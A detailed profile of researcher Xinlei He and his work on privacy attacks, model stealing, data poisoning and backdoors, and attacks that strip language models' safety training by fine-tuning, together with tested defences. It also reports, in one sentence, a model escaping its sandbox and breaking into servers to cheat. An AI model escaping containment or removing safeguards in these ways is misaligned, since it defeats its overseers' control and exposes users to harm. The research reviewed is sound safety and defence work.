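# Xinlei He's research on attacks against AI models, safety misalignment and the misuse of generative models

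## Xinlei He's career, research questions and stated views

Xinlei He (何新磊) is a computer scientist who studies how people can attack machine-learning models, undo their safety training or misuse them. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the examples. These parameters are numbers, and a large language model such as those behind ChatGPT has billions of them. Much of He's work follows from how training works. The examples may include private records or records that someone has tampered with, and anyone who has the parameters can keep adjusting them after the developer stops.

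### Career and place among the authors

Xinlei He earned a bachelor's degree in 2017 and a master's in January 2020 at Fudan University in Shanghai, with Yang Chen as his adviser for both. In February 2020 he began a doctorate under Yang Zhang at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany, which he finished in September 2023. His *CV* also lists a $20,000 Norton Labs Graduate Fellowship from 2022. In February 2024 he became an assistant professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), or HKUST (Guangzhou), in a joint post covering data science and the Internet of Things.

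He now appears to be at Wuhan University. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) lists him as corresponding author, with a Wuhan affiliation and e-mail address. It is unclear when he moved or with what title. His homepage still placed him at HKUST (Guangzhou) in January 2026, but its newest item dates from May 2024, so it is little help in dating the move.

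Almost all of He's papers have several authors. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. His CV from early 2024 lists him as first author on five of its 21 papers and joint first author on a sixth. Yang Zhang co-wrote all 17 of the conference papers and is last author on 16, so the doctoral work belongs to Zhang's research programme as much as to He's own.

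Since then He has mostly been last author. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language and computing, lists six papers from 2025 and 2026 on its author page *Xinlei He*, and he is last author on four. He is also last author on the image-to-3D paper. On two papers that matter a good deal for his views, he is third of six authors (*Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, by Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) and fifth of eight (*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, by Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024). He put his name to the opinions in both, but he may not have drafted them.

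### From private records to refusals

At Fudan, He studied the misuse of online platforms and published papers on finding malicious accounts in dating apps and location-based social networks. At CISPA, he began studying AI models, including what an outsider can learn from a model by using it.

Membership inference is the clearest case. The attacker already has a record, such as a neighbour's medical file, and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. Models often give more confident answers on examples they were trained on than on new ones, and that difference can be enough for the attacker to tell. If a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, an attacker who learns that the neighbour's file was used also learns the diagnosis.

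In model stealing, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records its answers and trains a copy on them. The owner loses something that was expensive to build, even though the attacker hasn't broken into any system.

On his homepage, He dates his first accepted paper on such attacks to September 2020. It was about stealing links from graph neural networks, which are models that work on networks such as friendships. He then worked on image models and on ML-Doctor, a joint assessment of several kinds of inference attack. In November 2023, three months before he joined HKUST (Guangzhou), he gave a talk there on encoders, *Secure Self-supervised Learning* (He, 2023). Encoders are models that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other models to use, and similar inputs get similar numbers. Developers can train encoders on unlabelled data, and many applications then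 build on the same encoder. The talk covered inference attacks on encoders, better ways of stealing them, and ways for their owners to protect their copyright.

Two papers accepted at conferences in 2023 were about poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from. An attacker can add random errors to the data, which make the model slightly worse overall, or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a certain word in the input, sets it off.

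Security researchers state a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because what an attack proves depends on what the attacker had to begin with. In the image-to-3D paper, for example, the attacker has a photograph of a dangerous object, an ordinary 3D printer and no professional design skills, and wants a usable copy of the object's shape.

The most important part of a threat model is often how much access the attacker has. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. White-box access also includes the model's parameters. Companies that keep a model on their own servers normally allow only black-box access, but anyone can get white-box access to a model whose developer publishes the parameters for download.

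During his doctorate, Xinlei He began to study harmful content as a subject in its own right. Conferences accepted his papers on online anti-China sentiment (March 2022), hateful memes (November 2022) and unsafe pictures from image generators (May 2023). In March 2023, he and his co-authors released MGTBench, a benchmark for detectors of machine-generated text (text that a language model wrote). *You Only Prompt Once*, on using language models against toxic content, followed within months. His work on harmful content overlapped with his earlier interests. He had been a teaching assistant for courses on both privacy and disinformation in 2020, and he continued to publish papers on attacks alongside the new ones.

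A detector, like a smoke alarm, can fail by going off when there is no fire or by staying silent when there is one. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real fires that the alarm catches. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The score is low if either one is low, so a detector can't get a good score by flagging everything.

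Since 2024, his work has focused much more on the safety of language models and of multimodal models, which also take in images. Safety alignment is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and keep its answers within accepted values. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Most fine-tuning has no harmful purpose, but a model trained on examples that comply with harmful requests may start complying with them too. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer out of a safety-aligned model without changing its parameters, for example by using a convincing story to justify the request.

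Researchers measure how well these attacks work by the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attempts that succeed. With a language model, a person or program has to judge whether each answer was harmful, and a stricter judge will get a lower rate from the same answers.

### Two senses of "misalignment"

Gong and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean "disruptions or failures in safety alignment". In their threat model, an attacker causes the failure, and the model does not acquire any aims in the process. The attacker wants a model that will follow plain harmful instructions. Training one from scratch would take a great deal of harmful data and computing power, so he removes the refusals from an aligned model, using as little of both as he can.

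Elsewhere in AI safety, "misalignment" more often means that a model pursues goals its makers and users do not share. The Tsinghua University researcher Dong Yinpeng touches on this distinction in DeepTech's interview *对话清华董胤蓬* (2026). He sees safety problems spreading from people who exploit models to models that actively deceive people. The interview came out two days after OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into servers to cheat.

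Either kind of misalignment can occur without the other. A model fine-tuned to help with weapons is misaligned in He's sense even though it does exactly what its user asks. A model that refuses every such request but lies about the work it has done would count as safely aligned in an experiment on refusals. A high success rate in his group's experiments is therefore evidence of how easily people can undo a model's safety training, but not evidence for or against models developing aims of their own.

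The papers do not separate misalignment attacks cleanly from jailbreaks. Gong and colleagues say that a misalignment attack alters the model's parameters and a jailbreak does not. But they also count changes to the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every user message, as a misalignment attack, even though these leave the parameters unchanged. A year earlier, Yi and colleagues had classed malicious fine-tuning as a form of jailbreak. He and Tianshuo Cong of Tsinghua are co-authors of both papers, so the difference seems to reflect usage that was still settling rather than a dispute. Readers comparing success rates across the two papers would need to check what each one counts.

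Gong and colleagues also hold that misalignment is more dangerous than jailbreaking, because the altered model answers harmful questions directly, without a specially crafted input. That seems right for people who already have the model's parameters or can use a company's fine-tuning service. Many others have neither, and a jailbreak typed into a chat window may be their only option.

### Views in print

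The broadest statement of He's views is *Artificial intelligence security and privacy* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a 90-page survey on which he is the first of 29 authors. He and his colleagues criticise earlier studies of threats to AI systems for covering too little ground in too little detail. They sort attacks and countermeasures by whether they apply during training or while the model is in use. They also separate systems trained in one place from those trained across many machines, and conventional models from large, general-purpose foundation models. They say data leaks and malicious code have already led to severe financial losses and breaches of privacy, and they hope the survey will prompt research into stronger defences.

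Yi and colleagues start their jailbreak survey from the premise that harmful material inevitably gets into a large language model's training data, which is why developers add safety alignment before release. They divide attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker can use the model's internal workings to search for wording that makes a harmful answer more likely, interfere with the probabilities from which the model picks each next word, or fine-tune the model. A black-box attacker can only work through the prompt, for example by wrapping the request in an invented scenario, rewriting it in another language, or having a second language model produce the attempts. They group defences into those that screen or alter the user's prompt and those that change the model or use another model to monitor it.

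Fine-tuning alarms them most. AutoDAN, a method that searches for readable attack prompts, succeeded at most 35% of the time on Llama-2-chat, a Meta model with relatively strong safety training. They contrast this with work by Zhan and colleagues, who fine-tuned an aligned model on as few as 340 harmful examples and found it 95% likely to give harmful outputs afterwards. Yang and colleagues needed only 100 examples and less than an hour on one graphics processor to make models far easier to jailbreak. These were separate experiments on models that are now old, so the size of the gap means little, but the finding that fine-tuning is the more effective attack is harder to dismiss because several teams reached it independently.

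Yi and colleagues go further and see "inherent risks in customizing LLMs through any form of fine-tuning". They are referring to a result from Qi and colleagues, whose models became less safe after fine-tuning on mostly harmless data. If this result holds widely, a company could accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it to answer customer e-mails. But one team's experiments are limited evidence for a claim about "any form" of fine-tuning, and how much safety a model loses presumably depends on the data and the method.

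Gong and colleagues attribute this fragility to the fact that safety alignment, in their view, removes none of a model's harmful knowledge and "merely teaches the model to refrain from responding". They also think that defenders' options depend heavily on who holds the parameters. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen the data that customers upload for fine-tuning, or restore the model's refusals afterwards. A developer who publishes the parameters has to put every defence in place before release, because the developer can't change copies on other people's computers.

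The 2026 image-to-3D paper is the best guide to He's views as a senior author. Liu and colleagues argue that no single safeguard is enough. They tested filters on the input image, changes to the model and filters on the finished shape, and found that each had its own weakness. Combining the safeguards cut the share of harmful shapes that got through to under 1%, but also wrongly blocked 11% of harmless requests, a high rate for a commercial service. They set out to show that the risk exists in current systems and do not claim that every generated object would work. They also chose not to release any printable files.

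No known paper, talk or interview gives Xinlei He's position on extinction risk, a pause in AI development or regulation.

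## Laboratory attacks on models, their training data and their ownership

Xinlei He's first attack on AI models targeted networks, such as friendships on a social platform or citations between papers. Computer scientists call a network a graph, its members nodes and the connections between them links. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that learns from a graph, often to classify its nodes. To judge whether an account is fake, for example, a GNN combines the account's own attributes with those of the accounts linked to it. It usually repeats this step, which brings in information from neighbours' neighbours too. This mixing makes GNNs useful, but it also leaves evidence of the links. The prediction for each of two linked nodes draws on the other's attributes, so the two predictions tend to be alike.

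### Recovering private links

He, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, used this trace for the first attack that recovers links from a GNN's predictions. A prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each class. Suppose a model's prediction is (0.90, 0.10) for account A, or 90% genuine and 10% fake, (0.85, 0.15) for account B and (0.20, 0.80) for account C. The distance between A and B is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07, and the distance between A and C is √(0.70² + 0.70²), or about 0.99. The attacker would therefore guess that A and B are linked. The guess can be wrong, since two unlinked accounts may also get similar predictions.

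The attacker could be an outside firm that builds a fake-account detector for a social network and sees its predictions while debugging it. Every version of the attack starts with this black-box access. The attacker may also know the nodes' attributes, some of the real links, or a shadow dataset, which is a separate graph for training a practice model. Each of the three is either available or not, which makes eight attacks.

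He and colleagues tested the attacks on three citation networks and five chemical datasets. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair ranks above a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. With predictions alone, the best distance measure scored 0.959 on the citation network Citeseer but only 0.635 on the chemical dataset ENZYMES. Knowing some of the real links helped most, raising the score to between 0.882 and 0.973 across all eight graphs, while the shadow dataset helped least.

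These scores make the attack look more practical than it is. The tests used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, but in a real network nearly all pairs are unlinked. On Citeseer, an automatic method for sorting the pairs found 99.1% of the links, and 78.8% of the pairs it flagged were real links. That implies it also flagged about 27% of the unlinked pairs. A network of 1,000 people with 5,000 friendships has 494,500 unlinked pairs, so the same error rates would produce about 132,000 false friendships alongside 4,955 real ones. An attacker who already had reason to suspect a link between two people would learn more than one trying to reconstruct the whole network.

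They tested one defence, revealing only the two largest probabilities in each prediction. On Citeseer, it barely reduced the AUC of the attack that used some known links, from 0.973 to 0.958. On the chemical dataset AIDS, the AUC fell further, from 0.961 to 0.855.

Later papers extended the attack. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes ten attacks on GNNs that can also process nodes absent from their training data. In *LinkThief*, Zhang (2024) noted that the original attack misses links between nodes with dissimilar predictions, and added knowledge of the graph's structure to find them. *DM4Steal* (2024) uses a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, and reports success even against GNNs with defences.

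### Membership inference and overfitting

Researchers had mostly blamed membership leaks on overfitting, which means that a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. Two of He's papers tested that explanation on newer ways of training. (A third, *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, from 2021, took membership inference to the nodes of a graph.)

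Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels. The encoder receives two altered versions of each photograph, perhaps cropped or recoloured, and learns to give them similar embeddings while keeping different photographs apart. *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning* (He and Zhang, 2021) compared contrastive models with conventionally trained ones on eight image datasets. On CIFAR100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the attack distinguished members of the training set from non-members with 93.1% accuracy on a conventional model but only 62.5% on a contrastive one. Guessing would give 50%. The contrastive model also overfitted much less. However, He and Zhang first trained all their contrastive encoders on a large set of unlabelled pictures, while the conventional models started from scratch, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data.

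The same encoders leaked more under attribute inference, in which an attacker uses a person's embedding to infer something the model wasn't meant to predict. He and Zhang trained models to classify faces by gender, then tried to infer race from the embeddings. They were right 70.1% of the time with a contrastive model and 42.2% with a conventional one. Always guessing the largest group would have been right 42.1% of the time, so the conventional model's embeddings revealed almost nothing about race. Contrastive learning keeps more of the information in a picture, which is useful to attackers as well as developers.

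Their defence, Talos, trains the encoder against a second model that tries to guess the sensitive attribute. They report that it reduced attribute inference without hurting accuracy or membership privacy. But the developer has to decide in advance which attribute to hide and collect labels for it, which loses part of the convenience of training on unlabelled data.

In *Semi-Leak*, He, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a clearer exception to the overfitting explanation. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The model predicts a label for an unlabelled picture and, if it is confident enough, learns to give the same label to a heavily altered version. The attack makes ten lightly altered and ten heavily altered copies of a picture and measures how well the model's predictions for them agree. Agreement suggests that the picture was in the training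 data.

On a model trained on CIFAR10 with 500 labelled pictures, this attack reached an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.722 for the best older method. The attack kept improving throughout training, even though the models were almost equally accurate on pictures they had trained on and new ones. A developer who checks only for a gap in accuracy would therefore miss the leak. The attack could identify training pictures because the models were more confident about them, whether or not they classified them correctly.

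He and colleagues tried four defences. Stopping the training early gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy, but it still cost some accuracy.

### One test bench for four attacks

Each of these papers used its own models and assumptions, so their results are hard to compare. In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) built software that runs several attacks on the same model: membership inference, attribute inference, model stealing and model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training examples such as a face. They trained five types of image model on each of four datasets, 20 models in all, and varied what access and data the attacker had.

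Membership inference worked best on STL10, the hardest dataset, and worst on Fashion-MNIST, the easiest, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. Model stealing worked best on Fashion-MNIST and worst on STL10. For one type of model, the stolen copy agreed with the original on 92.7% of Fashion-MNIST pictures but only 52.4% of STL10 pictures. Across the models, the success of the two attacks had a correlation of −0.821, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

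Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. An overfitted model treats its training examples differently from others, which helps membership inference. It also depends on details of those examples that an attacker does not have, which makes it harder to copy. With only four datasets, the correlation could reflect how hard each one is, but a second experiment makes that less likely. On two of the datasets, they varied only the length of training. As it increased from 10 to 100 passes through the data, membership inference improved and model stealing became less effective.

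They tested two defences. One of them, DP-SGD, limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise at each training step. The table gives results for a small image model with one of their two noise settings. A membership inference score of 50% is no better than guessing, and the model stealing score is the share of pictures on which the copy and the original agree.

| Dataset | Membership inference, before → after | Stealing, before → after | Model's own accuracy, before → after |
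|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 72.1% → 50.0% | 80.3% → 90.3% | 70.6% → 65.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 58.0% → 50.0% | 93.2% → 92.8% | 90.3% → 83.0% |
| STL10 (objects and animals) | 82.3% → 53.8% | 66.3% → 50.1% | 51.6% → 34.7% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 66.0% → 50.4% | 90.7% → 84.5% | 81.8% → 69.8% |

DP-SGD nearly eliminated membership inference. Liu and colleagues say that it generally did so without significantly damaging the models, but that is hard to reconcile with the result on STL10, where the model lost a third of its accuracy. On CelebA, DP-SGD made the model easier to steal. The other defence, knowledge distillation, trains a smaller model on the outputs of the original. It reduced accuracy very little but gave much weaker protection. On STL10, one membership inference attack fell only from 68.2% to 61.6%. Neither method defended against all four attacks.

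### Auditing models trained by reward

Much of the recent progress in language models' reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Good problem sets are expensive, and their owners may want to know whether a developer has used theirs without permission. The usual membership test checks whether a model assigns unusually high probability to a particular text. But in RLVR the model learns from its own attempts, so there is no fixed answer to check.

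Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, look for changes in behaviour instead. Their auditor has the parameters of the released model and of the version before RLVR. For each problem, both versions produce eight answers. The auditor measures how much the success rate has risen and how far the probabilities behind the answers have shifted, and a small classifier combines these measurements.

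They tested the method on two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using competition mathematics problems. It reached AUCs between 0.713 and 0.835, while no older method they adapted got above 0.645. When allowed to wrongly flag at most one in a thousand problems outside the training set, it correctly identified 7% to 15% of the training problems. These percentages are rough, because their breakdown covers only 508 problems, so that limit allows no false positives.

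The audit worked much better on problems the model had learned from. In one test of the larger model, the AUC was 0.937 for problems on which its success rate had changed or was still mixed, and 0.485 for those it could already solve every time. If a model had nothing to learn from a problem, the audit can't show whether the developer used that problem in training. False alarms tended to come from easy problems that the model had become better at solving by training on others.

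The main results also assume that the auditor has labelled examples similar to the suspect data. When Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on one model and used it on another, it worked fairly well if the models differed in size but much less well if they had been trained with different algorithms. The classifier is therefore better suited to deciding which models to investigate than to proving a case against one developer.

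Developers who want to hide the evidence have few good options if they publish the parameters. Adding noise to the model's outputs made little difference. Keeping the model closer to its earlier version also made little difference, except where it stopped the model from learning. Having another model paraphrase the answers cut one AUC from 0.712 to 0.545, but this works only against an auditor who sees only text.

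Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, confirmed part of this. They gave another Qwen model RLVR training on 640 problems and tested whether attacks could identify 64 of them as training data. Attacks based on the probability of the reference solution did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.494. After two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, the same kind of attack reached 0.908. RLVR did change the model's behaviour. Its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the 64 training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 others, though with so few problems that difference is only just distinguishable from chance. Dai and colleagues leave open whether an audit of behaviour would have detected it.

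### Stolen models and proof of ownership

Model stealing began with classifiers, and two papers on He's CV extend it to other kinds of model. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2022), by Shen, He and colleagues, targets GNNs that accept new nodes, so an attacker can query them with their own data. The GNNs in the link-stealing paper only make predictions for nodes already in their training graph, which limits the data an attacker can collect to copy the model.

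Sha, He and colleagues then used contrastive learning to copy image encoders in *Can't Steal? Cont-Steal!* (2023). Encoders are an attractive target because each output contains so much information. A classifier with ten classes returns ten probabilities, while even the smallest embeddings in the contrastive-learning study had 512 numbers.

The stealing attacks in *ML-Doctor* assume that the attacker already knows the target model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), by Zhang, He and colleagues, examines whether an attacker could steal such details from scientific plots. Researchers routinely publish charts of their models' behaviour, and few would think of them as a security risk.

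SSLGuard, which Cong, He and Zhang presented in 2022, is a watermarking scheme meant to help owners prove that an encoder was stolen. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner puts into a model and can later test for. A thief can train a copy on the encoder's outputs without using its parameters, so a useful watermark has to show up in the outputs and pass into the copy.

Xinlei He and colleagues have also studied whether ownership marks in language models survive model merging, which combines the parameters of several models into one with little or no further training. Someone could merge a stolen model with others to get its abilities and dilute the mark in the process. The absence of a mark in a merged model is therefore only weak evidence that the person who made it is innocent.

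### Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

The two poisoning papers on He's CV are about systems that learn from data their developers do not fully control. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2023), by Yang, He and colleagues, covers encoders that handle both pictures and text. These encoders learn from captioned pictures, often gathered from the web in numbers too large to check by hand. A poisoner could post pictures of knives with captions about toys, so that a search for toys brings up knives. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2024), by Cong, He and colleagues, covers models that keep adjusting themselves in use, as a car's vision system might do in fog. The poisoner needs no access to the original training data, because the model also learns from the inputs the poisoner sends it.

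Backdoors are a particular problem for people who download models that someone else has fine-tuned. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose one, because only the attacker knows the trigger. PEFTGuard, another project He has worked on, is a method for detecting backdoors in fine-tuned models.

### From laboratory models to released ones

Most of the results in this section come from models that the researchers trained themselves, often in conditions that favour the attacker. For *ML-Doctor*, Liu and colleagues resized every picture to 32 by 32 pixels and trained all 20 models until they were 100% accurate on their training data. The models were between 52% and 92% accurate on new pictures. Such large gaps make membership inference easier, and they might be much smaller in models that a company has tuned to work well on new data.

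*SecurityNet* (2024), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, including He, assesses vulnerabilities in publicly released models. More recently, Dai and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise training data from the internal activity of released language models. On Tulu 3, whose developers published its training data, the AUC never rose above 0.605. It reached 0.78 on Qwen2-7B, but there the training texts were older than the comparison texts, and the classifier may have detected their age.

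## Controlled tests of safety training and jailbreaks

By 2024, research teams had shown that fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals, but they used different test questions and standards of harm, so their results were hard to compare. Gong and colleagues ran several attacks and defences through the same tests and presented the results in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference. They asked whether models with different kinds of safety training are all vulnerable, which attack works best, what makes an attack more or less effective, and which defences work, both for developers who publish their models' parameters and for those who keep them private.

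They used three main models, each with about seven billion parameters. Meta trained Llama-2-7B-chat using example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kinds of answer people prefer. Beaver-7B's safety training used only RLHF, while Mistral-7B-Instruct learned only from example answers.

Gong and colleagues gave each model 50 requests that it should refuse and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers. Each answer changes the attack success rate (ASR) by 2 percentage points. Before any attack, the ASR was 2% for Llama, 40% for Beaver and 64% for Mistral, so Mistral had much less safety to lose than Llama. The researchers also measured accuracy on ordinary questions, because a model that no longer refuses is of little use to an attacker if its answers no longer make sense.

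With only fifty questions, chance in which ones were chosen could easily move Mistral's rate by 13 points either way. On a longer list of 346 requests, the rate was 78%. Gong and colleagues ran each attack three times, but repeating it on the same questions doesn't remove this uncertainty. Their largest effects are far too big to be affected by it, but it could matter for some of the smaller ones.

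### Four kinds of attack

The simplest attack replaces the developer's system prompt with a hostile one. This had little effect except on Mistral. Llama refused all 50 requests with every prompt, and Beaver's attack success rate (ASR) rose by at most 2 percentage points, but one hostile prompt raised Mistral's ASR from 64% to 90%.

Fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers was the most effective attack. Training Llama on 100 examples brought the attack success rate to 88% and barely changed the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. The table also includes three models that Gong and colleagues added as a check.

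| Model | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 88% | −0.3 |
| Beaver-7B | 40% | 86% | +0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 92% | +0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2% | 89% | +0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 86% | −2.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 30% | 80% | +0.3 |

The models' ASRs were far apart before the attack and close together after it, so a low ASR before an attack is a poor guide to how well a model will withstand one. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Llama's ASR was 91% after training on one set of ten examples and 8% after training on another set of ten. Training on a single harmful topic also raised Llama's ASR on the other topics, by 53 to 68 points. This suggests that refusal is largely one general behavior, which the model can lose all at once, rather than something it learns separately for each topic.

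Gong and colleagues' own attack, SSRA, trains a model to process harmful requests internally as if they were ordinary ones. The training needs no harmful answers, yet it raised Llama's ASR to 83.3% and lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points. The attacker needs the model's parameters, so SSRA threatens models whose parameters are published rather than a company's fine-tuning service.

The last attack, model editing, changes specific things a model has learned. It broke Llama's refusals but failed on Beaver and Mistral, where it often reduced accuracy without making the models more harmful.

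### What the combined score rewards

To rank the attacks, Gong and colleagues combined harm and usefulness in one number. They adapted it from a formula that economists use for how labour and capital together produce output:

score = ASR^0.3 × accuracy^0.7

Llama's score rose from about 23.7 before the attack (2.0^0.3 × 68.5^0.7) to about 73.6 after fine-tuning (88.0^0.3 × 68.2^0.7).

The formula multiplies its two parts, so the effect on the score depends on the proportional change in each. Doubling the ASR raises the score by 23%, while halving the accuracy cuts it by 38%. An attack that did both would lower the score by 24%. The weights therefore favour attacks that keep the model useful, which fits an attacker who wants a capable model without refusals.

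However, when the ASR is near zero, small changes in it have a large effect on the score. Going from 2% to 4%, a difference of one answer, raises the score by the same proportion as going from 44% to 88%. If Llama had refused the one request it complied with, its starting score would have been 0 instead of 23.7. Mistral gave 14 more harmful answers after fine-tuning, but its score rose by less than 9. The score is reasonable for comparing attacks on the same model but misleading for comparing models. Gong and colleagues don't explain why they chose weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

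### Filters, detoxification and re-alignment

Gong and colleagues tested four automatic filters that a company could use to screen fine-tuning data. The filters usually recognised more than 90% of harmless texts but were much less reliable on harmful ones. OpenAI's moderation service did well on abusive text from the web but poorly on harmful requests and answers, the kind of text a fine-tuning attack would contain. Fine-tuning Llama on ten harmful examples that two of the filters had failed to detect raised its attack success rate to 65%.

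Another defence, detoxification, aims to remove a model's harmful knowledge before release. One method cut Mistral's ASR from 64% to 8%, but fine-tuning then raised it to 82%. After fine-tuning, all three detoxified versions of Llama were above 84%. The best result came from another method, which cut Mistral's ASR to 34% before fine-tuning returned it to the original 64%. Gong and colleagues suggest that a well-aligned model produces so little harmful text that detoxification has little to work on.

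Gong and colleagues' own defence, SSRD, repairs a model after the damage. The company keeps the original model and compares how the two versions represent harmful requests internally, as lists of numbers. It then trains the altered model until its numbers are close to the original's again. SSRD needs only 50 harmful requests, without answers. For comparison, they also retrained the altered models in the ordinary way, on 1,000 requests with safe answers.

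SSRD worked well on three of the four Llama versions that had lost their refusals. One returned to 0% and two ended below 7%, but the fourth was still at 26%. Ordinary retraining left all four between 64% and 67%. SSRD also brought Beaver back to its original 40% or lower. It did little for Mistral, which stayed between 81% and 85%, and ordinary retraining did slightly better on that model. Gong and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weak safety training, since a method that restores the original model can't make it safer than it was. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral didn't get back to its original 64% either.

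SSRD could also help customers who mean no harm. When Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 harmless mathematics problems, Mistral's ASR rose to 80% with one training method and 90% with another. Llama's rose from 2% to 10%, a difference of only four answers that could be chance. Beaver's rose with one method and fell with the other. Mistral's result supports what Qi and colleagues found with mostly harmless data, though the size of the effect depends on the model. SSRD brought Llama's ASR back down to between 2% and 4% and preserved nearly all of its improvement in mathematics.

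Ordinary retraining raised the ASR of the mathematics versions of Llama to more than 60%, even though every answer in the training data was supposed to be safe. Gong and colleagues think it disrupted the refusals that Llama had learned through RLHF. SSRD's advantage on Llama is partly due to how badly ordinary retraining performed.

### Newer models and repeated attacks

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a similar contest on four models from 2024: Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and a later version of Mistral. Xinlei He was not involved, but his former adviser Yang Zhang was. They used 1,900 harmful questions, so individual answers affect their results much less.

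Three of the four models were still easy to misalign, and one fine-tuning method needed only 13 examples. Gemma 2 resisted five of the six methods, a better result than any model in the NDSS paper, but the sixth method still misaligned it. The attacks also harmed general performance more than Gong and colleagues had found. The method that needed the fewest examples reduced the models' average score on general benchmarks from 74.7 to 68.5.

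Restoring the refusals was less predictable than removing them. The best defence was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the safer of two answers. On Llama 3.1, it cut the share of unsafe answers by 76 percentage points after two of the attacks but had almost no effect after two others. It also reduced the model's general ability by 4 to 12 points.

Zhang and colleagues found that safety training can also make a model less safe. When an attack had failed to misalign Gemma 2, "realigning" the model anyway raised its share of unsafe answers by up to 40 percentage points. Together with the result on Llama, this is a good reason for companies to test a model after every round of safety training.

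In practice, attackers and defenders may take several turns. Gong and colleagues alternated attack and repair three times, and SSRD kept working on Llama and Beaver while the attacks gradually weakened. Zhang and colleagues ran five rounds on Llama 3.1 with a different repair method. Their attacks also weakened, but each repair left more unsafe answers than the one before, and the model slowly became less capable.

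### Compression as an accidental defence

A company with thousands of customers may have to store thousands of fine-tuned models. To save space, it can keep one copy of the base model and record only how each customer's version differs from it. BitDelta, an existing compression method, uses a single bit to record whether each parameter went up or down, and assigns the same magnitude to all the differences in a block of parameters.

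Suppose fine-tuning moves one parameter from 0.50 to 0.53 and another from −0.20 to −0.21. The changes are +0.03 and −0.01, and their average size is 0.02. The compressed model keeps the direction of each change but replaces its size with this average, so it uses 0.52 and −0.22 and loses the information about which changes were large. BitDelta then adjusts the shared size slightly to bring the model's outputs closer to those of the uncompressed version.

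In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024), Liu, Sun and colleagues, with He as corresponding author, found that this loss can remove much of the harm. They fine-tuned four models on 100 harmful examples and then compressed the resulting weight changes. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the ASR from 24% to 2%. The ASR fell only from 93% to 69% on Mistral and hardly changed on Qwen2, which fine-tuning hadn't made more harmful on that test. Ordinary compression of the whole model gave no protection.

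The reduction in risk of "up to 66.17%" in their abstract is the fall in Llama's average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, not in its ASR. Some of their ASRs also don't fit the harm scores beside them. For another attack on Mistral, they report an average score of 4.84 and an ASR of 45%, counting any score above 3 as a success. That ASR means 55% of the answers scored 3 or less, so the average could be at most 3.9. Llama's harm scores and ASRs both fell steeply, so the main finding probably holds, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

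Compression also removes some of the benefit of harmless fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B answered 63.9% of trivia questions correctly after such fine-tuning, but only 57.6% once compression was applied. Using two or three bits for each difference recovers most of the lost accuracy but slightly weakens the protection. Liu and colleagues tested attacks that were not designed with compression in mind, and an attacker who knew about it might do better.

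### Who decides that an attack worked

Gong et al. and Liu et al. both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples. One team measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 88% and the other 24%. They used different examples, training settings, test questions and judges, any of which could have contributed to the gap.

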